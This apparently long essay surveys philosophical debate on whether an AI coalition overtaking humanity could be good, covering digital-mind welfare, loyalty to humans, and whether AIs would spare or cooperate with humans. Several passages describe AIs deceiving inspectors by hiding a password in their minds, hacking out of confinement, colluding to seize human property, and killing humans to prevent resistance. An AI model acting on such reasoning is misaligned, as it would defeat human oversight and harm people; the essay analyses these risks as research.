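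Developers will be able to train AIs to attract sympathy. Christiano illustrates the danger with an automated PepsiCo that is better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who questions its right to the universe looks like a moral monster. It might have real feelings, in which case people should not be cruel to it, but they could still refuse to give it the galaxy. Christiano also acknowledges the opposite risk, that people will treat deserving AIs terribly, and thinks the remedy for both is to find out what the AIs are like.

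### Minds with outsized claims

The best argument for letting AIs prevail for their own sake is that their interests could be enormous. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Robert Nozick had used such beings, which he called utility monsters, as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might actually build them, and that such beings would also pose a problem for almost everyone who isn't a utilitarian.

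Digital minds could be cheap to support. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans and so experience many years in one calendar year, though the additional hardware would cost more. They might also feel greater pleasure. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A designer could build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human agony.

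Some of these routes give an AI less of a claim than they first seem to. If well-being is getting what one wants, a designer could make a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. That mind would be perfectly satisfied from the start, so taking resources from humans could not benefit it further, except by keeping it running or making more minds like it.

Even ordinary fairness could leave humans without enough to live on. Suppose a government pays each of 8 billion people a basic income of $10,000 a year, for a total of $80 trillion. Digital minds with an equal right to the payment then multiply until the population is 800 billion. If the budget stays the same, everyone's share falls to $100. A digital mind might live comfortably on that, but a human would starve. This result doesn't depend on digital minds mattering more than humans or having unusual feelings.

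*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper blurs the difference between one mind outweighing a human and a great many minds collectively outweighing one. The difference matters to people who reject simply adding up welfare across minds. They may deny that a billion slightly happier copies outweigh one human death, but they would find it harder to dismiss a billion copies that each face deletion.

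Deletion is also a reason to distinguish the interests of AIs from the success of their coalition. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour erasing obsolete minds and running newer ones on the same hardware. A coalition that won by being efficient might do this constantly to its own weaker members, and anyone who took those members' interests seriously would have reason to oppose it on their behalf. In general, strong needs are a reason to give someone help rather than power, just as a badly injured patient has the greatest claim on a hospital's resources but no claim to run it.

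Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, though that would be right if super-beneficiaries already existed and only total well-being mattered. Humans would then have to give up even the resources that keep them alive. The paper compares three options: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. By the standard of total well-being, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as the best one. For humans, it might be more than 90 percent as good as getting everything, because a civilization of digital minds could be so rich. If total resources grew a millionfold, 0.01 percent of them would be 100 times what humanity has today.

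So even minds with vastly greater claims than humans could leave humans very well off while giving up almost nothing. A coalition that refused could not justify this by its members' needs. Shulman and Bostrom consider the division easy to describe but hard to maintain, since the richer party might later take the rest. They suggest creating a large majority of well-off digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement.

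Parents teach their children to respect their elders, but many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect them. That objection to shaping descendants is harder to sustain for an AI that nobody has built yet, because its designers will give it some motives in any case, deliberately or through carelessness. An AI they made indifferent to humans would have had no more say in its motives than one they made considerate.

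## The view that human values set the standard

Anyone who chooses an AI's motives, or decides whether an AI coalition ought to win, needs a standard. Many writers think the standard has to be human values. This view rests on two separate claims, and people often defend one while relying on the other.

One claim, about standards, is that whoever judges the future uses their own values, so humans can only judge by human values. Someone who accepts this can still count a machine's happiness as much as a person's, since many humans value impartiality. The other claim, about loyalty, is that humans may favour humans even when an impartial count would favour the machines. A utilitarian can accept the first claim but not the second.

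### Why welcoming strange minds is a human value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, defends the view that human values set the standard in *Value is Fragile*. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. His claim doesn't require the future to contain humans. He would be happy with a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, and he expects one if things go well. But he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if somebody with power over the future wants it.

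To show how easily this could fail, he describes minds with all human values but one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it endlessly. Another might enjoy the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, without caring whether it had. A third might make real discoveries forever with nobody there to enjoy them, because it doesn't value experience. *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine digits of a friend's ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90 percent similar to the friend.

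Value is more fragile if its parts are multiplied than if they are averaged. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of consciousness, variety and contact with reality. A future that lacks only variety is worth 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 if its value is the product of the scores, and two thirds if its value is their average. Small flaws also lower a product more than an average. Three scores of 0.9 average 0.9 but multiply to about 0.73, which would fail Christiano's test for a good successor.

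Multiplying seems right for consciousness, since variety is worth little if nobody experiences it, but it is less obviously right for boredom. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with pleasant illusions, so they see great value in futures that Yudkowsky thinks nearly worthless.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers reply that any capable AI would have to get bored, because a mind that keeps doing the same thing stops finding better options. He answers that such a mind would explore only as much as exploring helped it achieve its goals, and would spend the rest of its time repeating the best option it had found. Humans, by contrast, want novelty for its own sake. An AI coalition might therefore keep inventing new technology and use it to make the same object over and over.

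Even Yudkowsky may not consider inheritance from humans strictly necessary. His *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these. So he judges minds by what they value, and ancestry matters to him mainly because he doubts that an AI would get the right values by chance.

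Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same case through parables in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. In one, humans travelling through space meet the drones of an Ant Queen. The drones say they would love to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but they offer to trade because the humans are too powerful. When the humans ask whether sentient beings naturally respect other sentient beings, the drones reply that this is particular to humans.

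The drones are competent traders and understand that humans have feelings. But they don't care about those feelings, and they would stop trading if they became strong enough to attack.

Soares uses another parable to answer people who hope that an AI with complicated goals will produce something worthwhile. In it, an AI kills everyone and fills many galaxies with puppet shows. The result is extremely complex because no two shows are alike, but nobody is watching them.

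He also answers the charge that he only wants AIs to have human tastes. He likes vanilla ice cream, but he doesn't need an AI to like it. He wants the AI to care that everyone gets ice cream they enjoy, and that aliens get whatever satisfies them. This wish is far more generous than a taste for vanilla, but it is still one that humans have and another mind might lack.

Reducing Suffering's *Posthuman multiculturalism* recommends appreciating alien and posthuman societies as sources of value in their own right, much as people learn to appreciate foreign cultures. But it suggests keeping some limits on what those societies do, such as a ban on causing excessive suffering, and humans would set those limits.

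Yudkowsky and Soares argue convincingly that some minds could lack generosity towards other minds, but they give less support for the prediction that AIs will lack it. Soares says he is stating his position more than arguing for it, and Yudkowsky relies on a long series of earlier essays. An AI that learned from human writing might also pick up some of this generosity, because it is not a random draw from all possible minds.

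### Would a good successor be aligned after all?

If people can approve of an AI only by their own values, Christiano's category of unaligned but good AIs may seem to have no members. One of the commenters who doubted that any unaligned AI could be good said that people can value someone else's pleasure without sharing it, but would not value an agent that wanted to suffer as much as possible. The commenter added that even the simulated civilization appeals to Christiano only because he hopes it is more or less friendly, in which case it is aligned.

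When reminded of Christiano's narrow definition of "aligned", the commenter replied that an AI's moral worth depends on what it does, so what it is trying to do matters only for predicting what it will do.

The commenter is right that every AI people approve of has met a human standard. But Christiano still preferred an aligned AI mainly because it would leave people free to change their minds later, which a successor that ignores instructions would not do. An AI coalition that filled the galaxy with things humans admire would be aligned in the commenter's sense, yet humans could not correct it if its projects changed.

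### Bernard Williams and the benevolent aliens

The best-known defence of loyalty to humans is *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture by the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams. An older tradition held that humans matter in the grand scheme of things, for instance because God takes a special interest in them. Williams thought there was no grand scheme in which humans could be important or unimportant, but that they are important to one another. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) quotes his example of a burning building. If people hear that human beings are trapped inside, they send all the help they can without first asking what those humans are like.

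Critics want a further reason for giving weight to being human. Many of them think that what matters is sentience, rationality or the capacity for moral choice, whoever has it. Williams asked why those properties should count. If they count because people value them, he argued, people also value being human. If they are "simply better", critics need to explain how they could be better independently of what anyone values.

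*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, raises the good objection that humans also judge from a human point of view when they conclude that they matter no more than other creatures. Giving up the point of view of the universe therefore doesn't favour either side. Someone may agree with Yudkowsky that all standards come from the judge and still use an impartial one, so loyalty to humans needs its own defence. The notes also question the burning building example, because rescuers might not try so hard if they learned that the person inside was permanently unconscious.

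Williams's own defence relies on a story about aliens, which Grau describes in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016). The aliens are cleverer and morally better than humans, and they conclude that the universe would improve if they got rid of human prejudices. They can do this painlessly, but they would also have to remove some of humanity's cultural and other peculiarities. In a harsher version, they would remove humans altogether. Williams doubted that his critics could reject either plan without appealing to the loyalty they call a prejudice. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011) quotes him as saying that the only question left is "Which side are you on?" He compared humans who resist to a people defending its culture against another that wants to absorb it.

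Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher best known for his work on animals, answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could decide to remove humanity, but he thinks humans should accept that decision if it really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Julian Savulescu, another critic, thinks humans could act out of self-interest and resist aliens who wanted to kill them. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether an impartial moralist could justify resistance on moral grounds.

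The gentler aliens are the harder case, and they resemble an AI coalition that runs the world well and quietly adjusts people to fit. An impartial moralist has a better answer than Savulescu's. It seems wrong to alter people's minds without their consent, and it would be equally wrong for humans to do it to peaceful aliens. Anyone who thinks so can resist the aliens without being loyal to the human species. But this answer does not help against aliens who ask permission and persuade most people to agree. Those who still refused would have to say that they value human life as it is.

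### Keeping what already exists

As Pugh and colleagues explain, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something better could replace them. In their example, someone could build a more beautiful Great Pyramid only by demolishing the original. Many people would refuse because they value this particular pyramid, not just how beautiful it is. A family may also keep a shaky dining table because a grandfather made it, though it has no value to anyone else. Cohen thought humans have both kinds of reason to preserve humanity, because human beings are valuable creatures that already exist and because "they are us".

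An AI could share the first reason, since even a visitor from another planet can see why nobody should knock down the Great Pyramid. It would not share the second, just as the visitor has no special interest in the dining table. Cohen accepted that enough new value could outweigh the bias, so his view supports turning down a slightly better AI future more strongly than turning down one that is a million times better.

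*Why I am not a successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires biological bodies. It bases its objection to successionism on a preference for one's own kind, like the preference people have for their own relatives. Someone who loves their family would not sterilise or kill them to make room for kinder and cleverer strangers.

The essay accepts very gradual change if each generation endorses the next, as when apes slowly became human. It contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat until the llamas become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay allows that even a very fast version of the gradual change might be acceptable, in which a family lives on as accurate uploads and its descendants eventually leave the computer. But every generation in between would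 have to live a full life, because parents value their children for more than the grandchildren they produce.

The essay calls this preference biologically hardwired. One reader replied that he also has a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Most people, though, endorse loving their families when they think about it, and few endorse cruelty. Loyalty to the human species also has to be something people endorse when they think about it, and it is less clear that they would, since most humans are strangers to one another.

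### The charge of speciesism

Singer popularised the term "speciesism" for what Williams was defending. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition, a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. The charge is that "she's human" is no better a reason to favour someone than "she's white", because both amount to "she's one of us", with a bigger group in the first case.

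Williams replied that racists usually offer false excuses, such as claims about intelligence, while people who favour humans mostly give no further reason and feel no need for one. Savulescu answers that a racist could also stop making excuses and treat race as a basic reason. That would hardly improve racism, so the difference is a poor defence of loyalty to humans. Williams himself admitted that the difference did not rule out that favouring humans was a prejudice.

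Savulescu also calls species an arbitrary category, since it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't care much, which he takes as evidence that species doesn't matter. Grau concludes instead that people would still regard their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is about sharing a form of life and has little to do with biology.

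Grau's reply answers the charge that Williams values human chromosomes for their own sake, but it could also apply to some AIs. If silicon neighbours count as human because they have always lived among us, an AI that grew up in a family and shared its troubles might come to count too. An AI coalition whose members dealt mainly with each other would have a much weaker claim.

Pugh and colleagues ask which attachments justify favouritism. Suppose a rescuer can save either two drowning strangers or one other drowning person. Many people would allow the rescuer to save the one if he is the rescuer's brother, but nobody should accept the excuse that he is of the rescuer's race. One way to explain the difference is that only valuable relationships justify favouritism. Anyone defending loyalty to the species would then need some evidence that being fellow humans is a valuable relationship, more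 like kinship than like race.

In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor, the philosopher Jeff McMahan treats belonging to the same species as morally similar to belonging to the same race. He thinks special relationships can strengthen the reasons for helping someone, but how much depends on the relationship. A parent has much more reason to help her own child than a stranger's, while sharing a nationality or a species with someone adds little.

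His other objection, which may matter more, is that loyalty can affect whom people help without justifying harm to outsiders. A father has more reason to feed his own child than a stranger's, but his reason not to kill a stranger's child isn't much weaker than his reason not to kill his own.

Both objections apply to the AI coalition. In the earlier example with w at 0.7, the coalition's future was worth 0.67 and the human future 0.50. Loyal humans could still prefer their own future if they gave a unit of human value more than about 1.33 times the weight of a unit of AI value (0.67 / 0.50), which is a modest bias. But if the coalition's future were worth 100 times the human one, they would have to weight human value more than 100 times as heavily, which is a stronger bias than many people would allow even a parent to have toward a child.

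McMahan's point about harm also limits what loyal humans may do. They could refuse to build the coalition or to give it their property. But if its members were moral patients and had attacked nobody, loyalty alone would not entitle humans to destroy them.

### Which human values?

People who appeal to human values assume that humans broadly agree on them. Humans often do agree in everyday cases. For example, almost everyone thinks it is wrong to steal from the poor. But Carlsmith cites the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that run together through the middle of a city and then end up on opposite sides of it. Taken to extremes, one system might recommend filling the universe with drugged, blissful rats, and another might recommend singing hymns forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

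Something similar happens when an AI's goals differ slightly from human ones. The goals may agree in ordinary situations, but an AI that can rearrange all the matter it reaches will search far beyond those situations for whatever scores highest by its own goals, and there a high score by its goals may no longer indicate a high score by human ones. Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't specific to AIs. If tiny differences ruin everything, most humans are like paperclip maximisers to one another. A person might even have to distrust her future self, who could come to want something slightly different after reading a book or falling in love.

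He doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many humans with absolute power would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. This may be because humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough, but he says nobody has shown that they would. Or value may be less fragile than Yudkowsky believes. That would be good news about AIs, since some of them might also differ from us without being disastrous.

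Until people know how far they would agree, the verdict on an AI coalition depends on which values they use to judge it. Suppose that of every 100 people today, 80 oppose any AI takeover and 20 would accept one by AIs that flourish. A majority would then reject even a coalition of flourishing AIs. But if careful thought would change the minds of 40 opponents, a majority of 60 would accept it. If the two sides instead divided resources in proportion to their numbers, the coalition could have a fifth of the resources before that reflection and three fifths after it. A coalition of unfeeling paperclip makers would get nothing under either rule, unless some people valued paperclips.

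Present values have the advantage that people can be asked about them. Several readers of *Why I am not a successionist* thought it obvious that most people today don't want AI to replace humanity. But present values include mistakes that people would be glad to correct. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* warned that it is easy to wreck people by giving them power before wisdom. Many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. An AI coalition could therefore do great damage just by granting every request.

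Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is to follow what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. This could lead to a future that few people today would choose. One reader of the successionist essay thought that most people might, on reflection, accept some form of AI succession, and might even regard having an unenhanced child as abuse. Parents who still wanted an ordinary child would then be going against humanity's considered values. Another reader noted that the result might depend heavily on the opinions people started with, which would give everyone a motive to manipulate those opinions beforehand.

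An AI coalition could also claim to know already that people would welcome its rule if they thought about it for a thousand years. Even if this were true, people would have little way to check it except by doing some of the thinking themselves, and they would need to keep control while they did.

A compromise would avoid choosing one set of values for everybody. In the same discussion, someone imagined Mundane Mandy, who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, and Galaxy-brain Gavin, who wants as much value as possible and doesn't care what kind of mind enjoys it. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years of Earth, and Gavin would get the rest. If civilization can reach 10 billion light years, Mandy's share of the volume is (1/10)³, or one thousandth, which is still vastly more than she needs. Under this deal, a flourishing AI coalition could have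 nearly all of space without displacing anyone on Earth.

Others doubted that the deal was fair, since Mandy would be risking everything she loves for Gavin's utopia. Dividing space works well for people who want to live in their own way, but it does nothing for people who care about what happens on the other side of the line. Someone who is horrified by factory farms and wants them gone everywhere would not feel better because another region was full of vegans.

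### What follows if there are moral facts

All of this assumes that human values, in some form, are the final standard. Moral realists may disagree, because they think some moral claims, like claims about physics, are true regardless of what anyone believes. If they are right, an AI that was better than humans at physics might also be better at ethics, and human opinion would be evidence about what is right but would not settle it. Not everyone who works on alignment treats human values as final either. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2024 account of alignment does not require an aligned AI to preserve the values of any one society, or even "human" values in general.

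If moral realism is true, humans who oppose an AI coalition might be making a moral mistake that the coalition could explain to them, so they should listen to its arguments. But its success would be weak evidence that the arguments were sound. Yudkowsky observes that false beliefs about the world get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, while nothing comparable corrects a bad goal. A coalition with false beliefs about engineering would build bridges that fell down, but it could keep succeeding indefinitely while wrongly believing that human suffering didn't matter.

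Knowing moral facts might also leave an AI unmoved. Williams thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead them to it from motives they already have. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires, and reflection can change them, so his view is less permissive than it first sounds. Still, sound reasoning may never lead from wanting paperclips to sparing humans. Savulescu holds that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. Even if he is right, the Ant Queen could ignore that reason.

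Realism doesn't automatically count against loyalty either. Grau points out that if some reasons are independent of what anyone wants, one of them might be a reason for humans to care especially about humans. A perfectly informed AI might then tell people that they were right to resist it.

Anti-realists think there are no facts about what is good that are independent of anyone's values. On this view, an AI coalition's approval of itself and the future it would make shows only what the coalition wants. Humans don't have to defer to that approval, even if the coalition is cleverer than they are.

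By the same reasoning, humans have no authority over the coalition. Their horror at a galaxy of paperclips gives the AIs evidence only of what humans want. "Human values" also have less authority among humans, since one person's considered values would not bind someone who had reflected just as carefully and reached different ones. People still care about some of the same things and can act together to protect them. An anti-realist can care as much as anyone about strangers, animals and alien minds, even though she doesn't think any moral facts independent of what people value support her concern.

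### When the AIs are loyal too

If humans may favour other humans for being human, it is hard to see why AIs may not favour other AIs. A coalition loyal to AIs could make the same arguments about identity and belonging that Williams made for humans. Each side would then have the same kind of reason to want to win, and because the stronger side would get its way, critics may conclude that the appeal to loyalty amounts to "might makes right".

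The view that human values set the standard doesn't quite amount to believing that might makes right, which would mean that the winner was right because it won. People who favor their own side out of loyalty don't think this. Two mothers whose children apply for the last place at a school can each hope that her own child gets it, and the mother whose child loses out doesn't have to agree that the better child won. Similarly, if the AIs prevailed, humans could go on regretting it, but they could not consistently say that the AIs acted wrongly just by preferring AIs.

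If humans want to object to more than the fact that they lost, they need limits on loyalty that apply to both sides. One such limit is McMahan's rule that loyalty doesn't excuse harm. Carlsmith adds that human ethics already contains a great deal of advice about living with people who want different things, including respecting their boundaries and giving some weight to their wishes because they are theirs. He thinks humans should try to be creatures that aliens would not dread creating.

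Carlsmith tests these norms by imagining humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and fill their garages with boxes of paperclips bought with their own money. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors, but it would stop them if they murdered their neighbours for the metal. So if AIs kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments, humans can object on grounds that have nothing to do with species.

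He is much less sure what these norms imply if the paperclip lovers break no rules but gradually come to determine the future. If they own 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 1 percent, they will own half of it after about 118 years without robbing anybody. Humans who lost control of the future to an AI coalition in this way could say that the result was terrible by their standards, or that they had good reason to change the rules before it happened, but they would have trouble finding an act that wronged them.

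Limits on loyalty also protect humans only if the AIs respect them. A realist can say that AIs who ignored them would be acting wrongly, and an anti-realist can condemn those AIs by her own standards, but neither judgement would stop the AIs from attacking. Carlsmith notes that people have never relied on shared values alone for protection from one another. They also divide power, so that their safety doesn't depend on what any one person would do with absolute power.

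A commenter on his essay thought this made the arrival of powerful beings with different values less alarming. Population growth also adds people with different values and shrinks each person's share of power, but the commenter doubted that anyone would be better off with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. Newcomers bring ideas and trade as well as competition. The commenter acknowledged that things could go very badly if the newcomers were AIs that formed a natural coalition against humans.

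## Whether the AIs' cooperation would extend to humans

Whether powerful AIs would include humans in a coalition or form one against them depends partly on why AIs cooperate. Many people hope that an agent rational enough to cooperate with other AIs would cooperate with humans for the same reasons, but Nate Soares thinks those reasons give the agent no motive to spare anyone who cannot read its mind.

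### The rock marked "cooperate"

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues that a paperclip maximiser cooperates only when it gets more paperclips that way, even if it follows logical decision theory. This is his name for a family of theories that includes the updateless theory behind Christiano's exchange of worlds. Two agents that follow logical decision theory and understand each other cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even though neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Soares is responding to people who have concluded from this that such agents are friendly, and that even a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars.

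He illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, box B holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in box A only if it predicted that the player would take only box A. The kind of agent Soares describes treats the prediction as depending on its choice. If the predictor is right with probability p, the agent expects p × $1,000,000 from taking box A alone, and (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking both. The first is larger whenever p is above 0.5005, which is slightly better than chance. In Soares's variant, the predictor fills box A whatever it expects, so the same agent takes both boxes.

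For the same reason, the agent defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock's "choice" stays the same whatever the agent does, so the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Soares thinks humanity is on course to be in the rock's position. People who release an AI without being able to tell how it will treat them have already made their choice, and they would have made the same one if the AI had been planning to betray them.

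However, some good cooperators, such as FairBot, cooperate with rocks, because it is easy to prove that a rock will cooperate. A stricter program could also demand proof that the other player would defect against a program that always defects. Two copies of it can still cooperate with each other, but each would get 5 from a rock where FairBot gets 3. A coalition could therefore coordinate perfectly under either rule, but competition would favour the stricter one wherever there are many rocks to exploit and nobody punishes exploiting them.

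Soares accepts that punishment could change the answer. If 10 percent of players are rocks, and the other 90 percent cooperate only with players who spare rocks, an agent that spares rocks gets 3 from everyone. One that exploits them gets 5 from each rock and 1 from everybody else, an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. If the share of rocks is r, exploiting them yields an average of 1 + 4r, which exceeds 3 only when r is above one half.

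Soares doubts that the universe contains many protectors of rocks. He also thinks their wealth matters more than their number, because an AI that cheated humans out of half the reachable universe would probably gain more than disapproving aliens could offer it. Critch's work on Schelling goodness gives some reason to expect more protectors than Soares expects, but an AI would still have to believe that they existed and could make it worse off.

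### Humans who hold the key

Humans have something to offer an AI while it is still locked up, because they can release it. They could demand half of the reachable universe in return, though Soares argues that this deal would probably fail even if humans were in full control. He expects that a superintelligence would instead hack its way out, or that some bureaucracy would release it because a competitor was close behind.

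Suppose humans release any AI that passes their inspection, and every honest AI passes. An honest AI keeps half the universe and gives humans the rest, while a dishonest one keeps everything if it passes and nothing if it is caught. If inspectors catch dishonest AIs with probability d, a dishonest AI keeps 1 − d of the universe on average, so an AI does better by being honest only when d is above one half. If humans ask for a share s instead of half, an honest AI keeps 1 − s and does better than a dishonest one when d is above s.

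Soares imagines inspectors who do not fully understand a mind and guess that it has a 50 percent chance of being honest. They release it because a quarter of the universe, on average, sounds better than what they expect from the next AI. They would make the same guess about a dishonest AI that looked the same, so d is zero for these inspectors.

An AI that meant to keep its word would want humans to be able to verify that, but it would gain even more by only appearing trustworthy. Soares suggests that it could hide a password, such as "potato", in an obscure part of its mind and cooperate only with those able to find it. Another superintelligence would find the password and get cooperation, but humans would release the AI because they understood most of its mind, miss the password and get nothing in return. AIs built this way could keep all their agreements with one another while breaking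 all those they made with humans.

The deal would also require humans to specify precisely what the AI should do with their half of the universe, so that it could not meet the terms with something worthless. If several AIs were nearly ready, the next one could offer the first better terms than humans could, and the first might bargain with it instead. Soares thinks people who could solve all these problems could probably build an AI that wanted good things in the first place.

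This argument is persuasive about humans working alone. An AI that was good at reading other minds might help them, but they would first have to know that the AI was honest.

Some of the disagreement about Soares's argument is historical. In one discussion, a participant pointed out that the original prisoner's dilemma forbids the players to observe each other's choices. Yudkowsky later suggested that the players could still make their choices depend on each other by simulation or logical inference. The participant thought Yudkowsky was too optimistic about humans' ability to do this with an AI. The other side agreed that an AI would gladly trade with humans who could reliably predict it, but both sides doubted that humans could do so. They therefore disagreed much less about how AIs would behave than about the history of the idea.

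### A small enough request

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has replied that sparing humans may take so little of an AI's resources that slight concern for them, or a small trade, would be enough reason to do it. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that had taken over the solar system could leave the Earth its sunlight if it were willing to give up even one billionth of its energy for humanity's sake.

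A small request also seems to make trade easier, because the AI does better by being honest when d is above s. If humans ask for a single star system, s is about one in 38 billion trillion, the probability of getting 75 heads in a row. The AI probably could not be that confident that humans had failed to read its mind.

Soares thinks that after its release, an AI could use the resources of a whole star to study human brains and records and find out whether anyone had looked in the right place when inspecting it. It could then reward humans who had really checked and cheat those who had not. It would lose nothing with careful inspectors by doing this, so Soares considers even a tiny reward to careless ones a waste, since a paperclip-making AI could turn a single star system into a great many paperclips.

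Soares's answer works against the argument from trade, but it does not apply to an AI that cares slightly about humans, because such an AI would spare them whether or not humans had inspected it. He replies separately that getting an AI to have any real kindness is about as hard as the whole alignment problem. That reply is less convincing for a very weak concern, which an AI might pick up from human writing, than for a strong one.

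Whether an AI would spare resources for humans depends on the form of its concern for them as well as its strength. Take an AI that values each unit of resources at 1 if it is used to make paperclips and at 0.001 if humans use it. However much this AI owns, it will always prefer to use the next unit for paperclips, so humans get nothing. Another AI might value humanity's survival, as a single good, at a billionth of everything it could ever own. It would give up anything up to that amount to keep humans alive, and the Earth's sunlight is worth much less than that. Greenblatt's hope depends on AIs being more like the second one, or on their losing interest in extra paperclips once they have enough.

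Sparing humans could also require the AIs to accept risk, in addition to giving up the sunlight humans use. During a takeover, humans might resist or build a rival AI, and killing them early would remove that danger. An AI that only wanted some humans to exist might keep them in conditions they would hate.

Other people hope that an AI might spare humans in case it is living in a simulation whose owners reward kindness. Soares asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans in particular, rather than skill at making corkscrews. Humans could promise that, if the AI gave them half the universe, they would run such simulations themselves and reward it with 1 percent of the universe. But the AI would then end up with 51 percent of the universe, when it could have kept all of it.

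Soares finds it more plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. Some humans might then live again, because of the aliens' compassion rather than any cooperativeness in the AI.

### Two AIs and humanity

Soares mostly considers one AI facing humanity. When AIs form a coalition, humans also have to compete with the AIs' opportunities to work with each other. The table uses invented figures for two AIs, A and B, and the humans, H. It shows what each group could produce, first when nobody can take H's property and then when A and B can seize it together.

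| Who works together | H's property is safe | A and B can seize it |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 10 | 10 |
| H alone | 10 | 0 |
| A and B | 100 | 108 |
| A and H, or B and H | 25 | 25 |
| All three | 112 | 112 |

The three parties produce the most, 112, by working together, so they have a reason to make a deal. A division of the 112 is stable if no party or pair could do better by leaving. Economists call the set of stable divisions the core. In the first case, A and B can produce 100 without humans and will not accept less, which leaves at most 12 for humans. Humans can produce 10 alone and will not accept less, so they get between 10 and 12. An equal split would give each party about 37, but A and B would then have about 75 between them and would do better without humans.

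Humans cannot improve their position by playing the AIs off against each other. If H needs at least 10, it can offer A at most 25 − 10 = 15 to leave B, but A gets around 50 by staying.

Humans get little in this example because they add little to what A and B can produce without them, not because anyone dislikes them. The most they can get is 112 minus what A and B can produce on their own, so it falls as the AIs get better at working together. If A and B distrusted each other and could produce only 60 without human help, humans could get up to 52. People who admire the AIs' coordination may not notice that it reduces what humans can get for cooperating.

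Humans do much worse if the AIs can seize what they own. Without a deal, A and B can take the 10 that H owns, losing 2 of it in the process, which leaves them with 100 + 8 = 108 and humans with nothing. A deal brings the total to 112, so A and B will accept no division that gives H more than 112 − 108 = 4. Including humans now adds 4 to the total instead of 2, because a deal also avoids the losses from seizure, yet humans end up with less than half of what they started with.

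A and B cooperate equally well in both cases. They keep all their promises to each other and still produce 100 from their own work. The cases differ in whether anything protects humans from them. An AI could protect humans by refusing to take part in a seizure. If seizure needs both AIs and A refuses, the figures are the same as in the first case, and humans get at least 10.

### Shared law and the story of Atlantis

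Robin Hanson compares humans to retirees abroad and expects the law that AIs use among themselves to give humans this protection. The example of A and B helps explain why AIs might keep such a law even though humans are weak. If other AIs saw A and B rob humans, they might wonder whether they would be next and become less willing to trade. Robbing humans raises what A and B have from 100 to 108, so they would leave humans alone if the resulting loss of trust reduced that total by more than 8.

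Dai objected that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves. AIs that stay separate but can read each other's code might not need to protect humans either. They could verify that a potential partner respects the property of AIs but makes an exception for humans. If that partner then robbed humans, the other AIs would learn nothing new about how it would treat AIs. Shared law protects humans best when AIs cannot easily make or check such exceptions.

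Hanson also doubts that AIs would form a bloc against humans. People who fear this often say that humans may end up like horses, which lost their place in the economy to machines and have always been at humanity's mercy. Those on Hanson's side reply that horses are much worse at coordinating than humans. Horses also did not build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human began by serving a particular horse, whereas AIs will start out working for particular people and firms. An AI that manages a hospital may have more to gain from its patients and staff than from an AI that trades shipping contracts.

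Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks the comparison with horses supports the opposite conclusion. He argues that at some point in prehistory, horses could have defeated humans if they had worked together. Even in the 1900s they could have gone on strike for better conditions, but they were not clever enough. He expects humans to be similarly bad at coordinating compared with AIs. He agrees that building the AIs gives people a huge advantage, but only if people use it to align the AIs or limit what the AIs can do.

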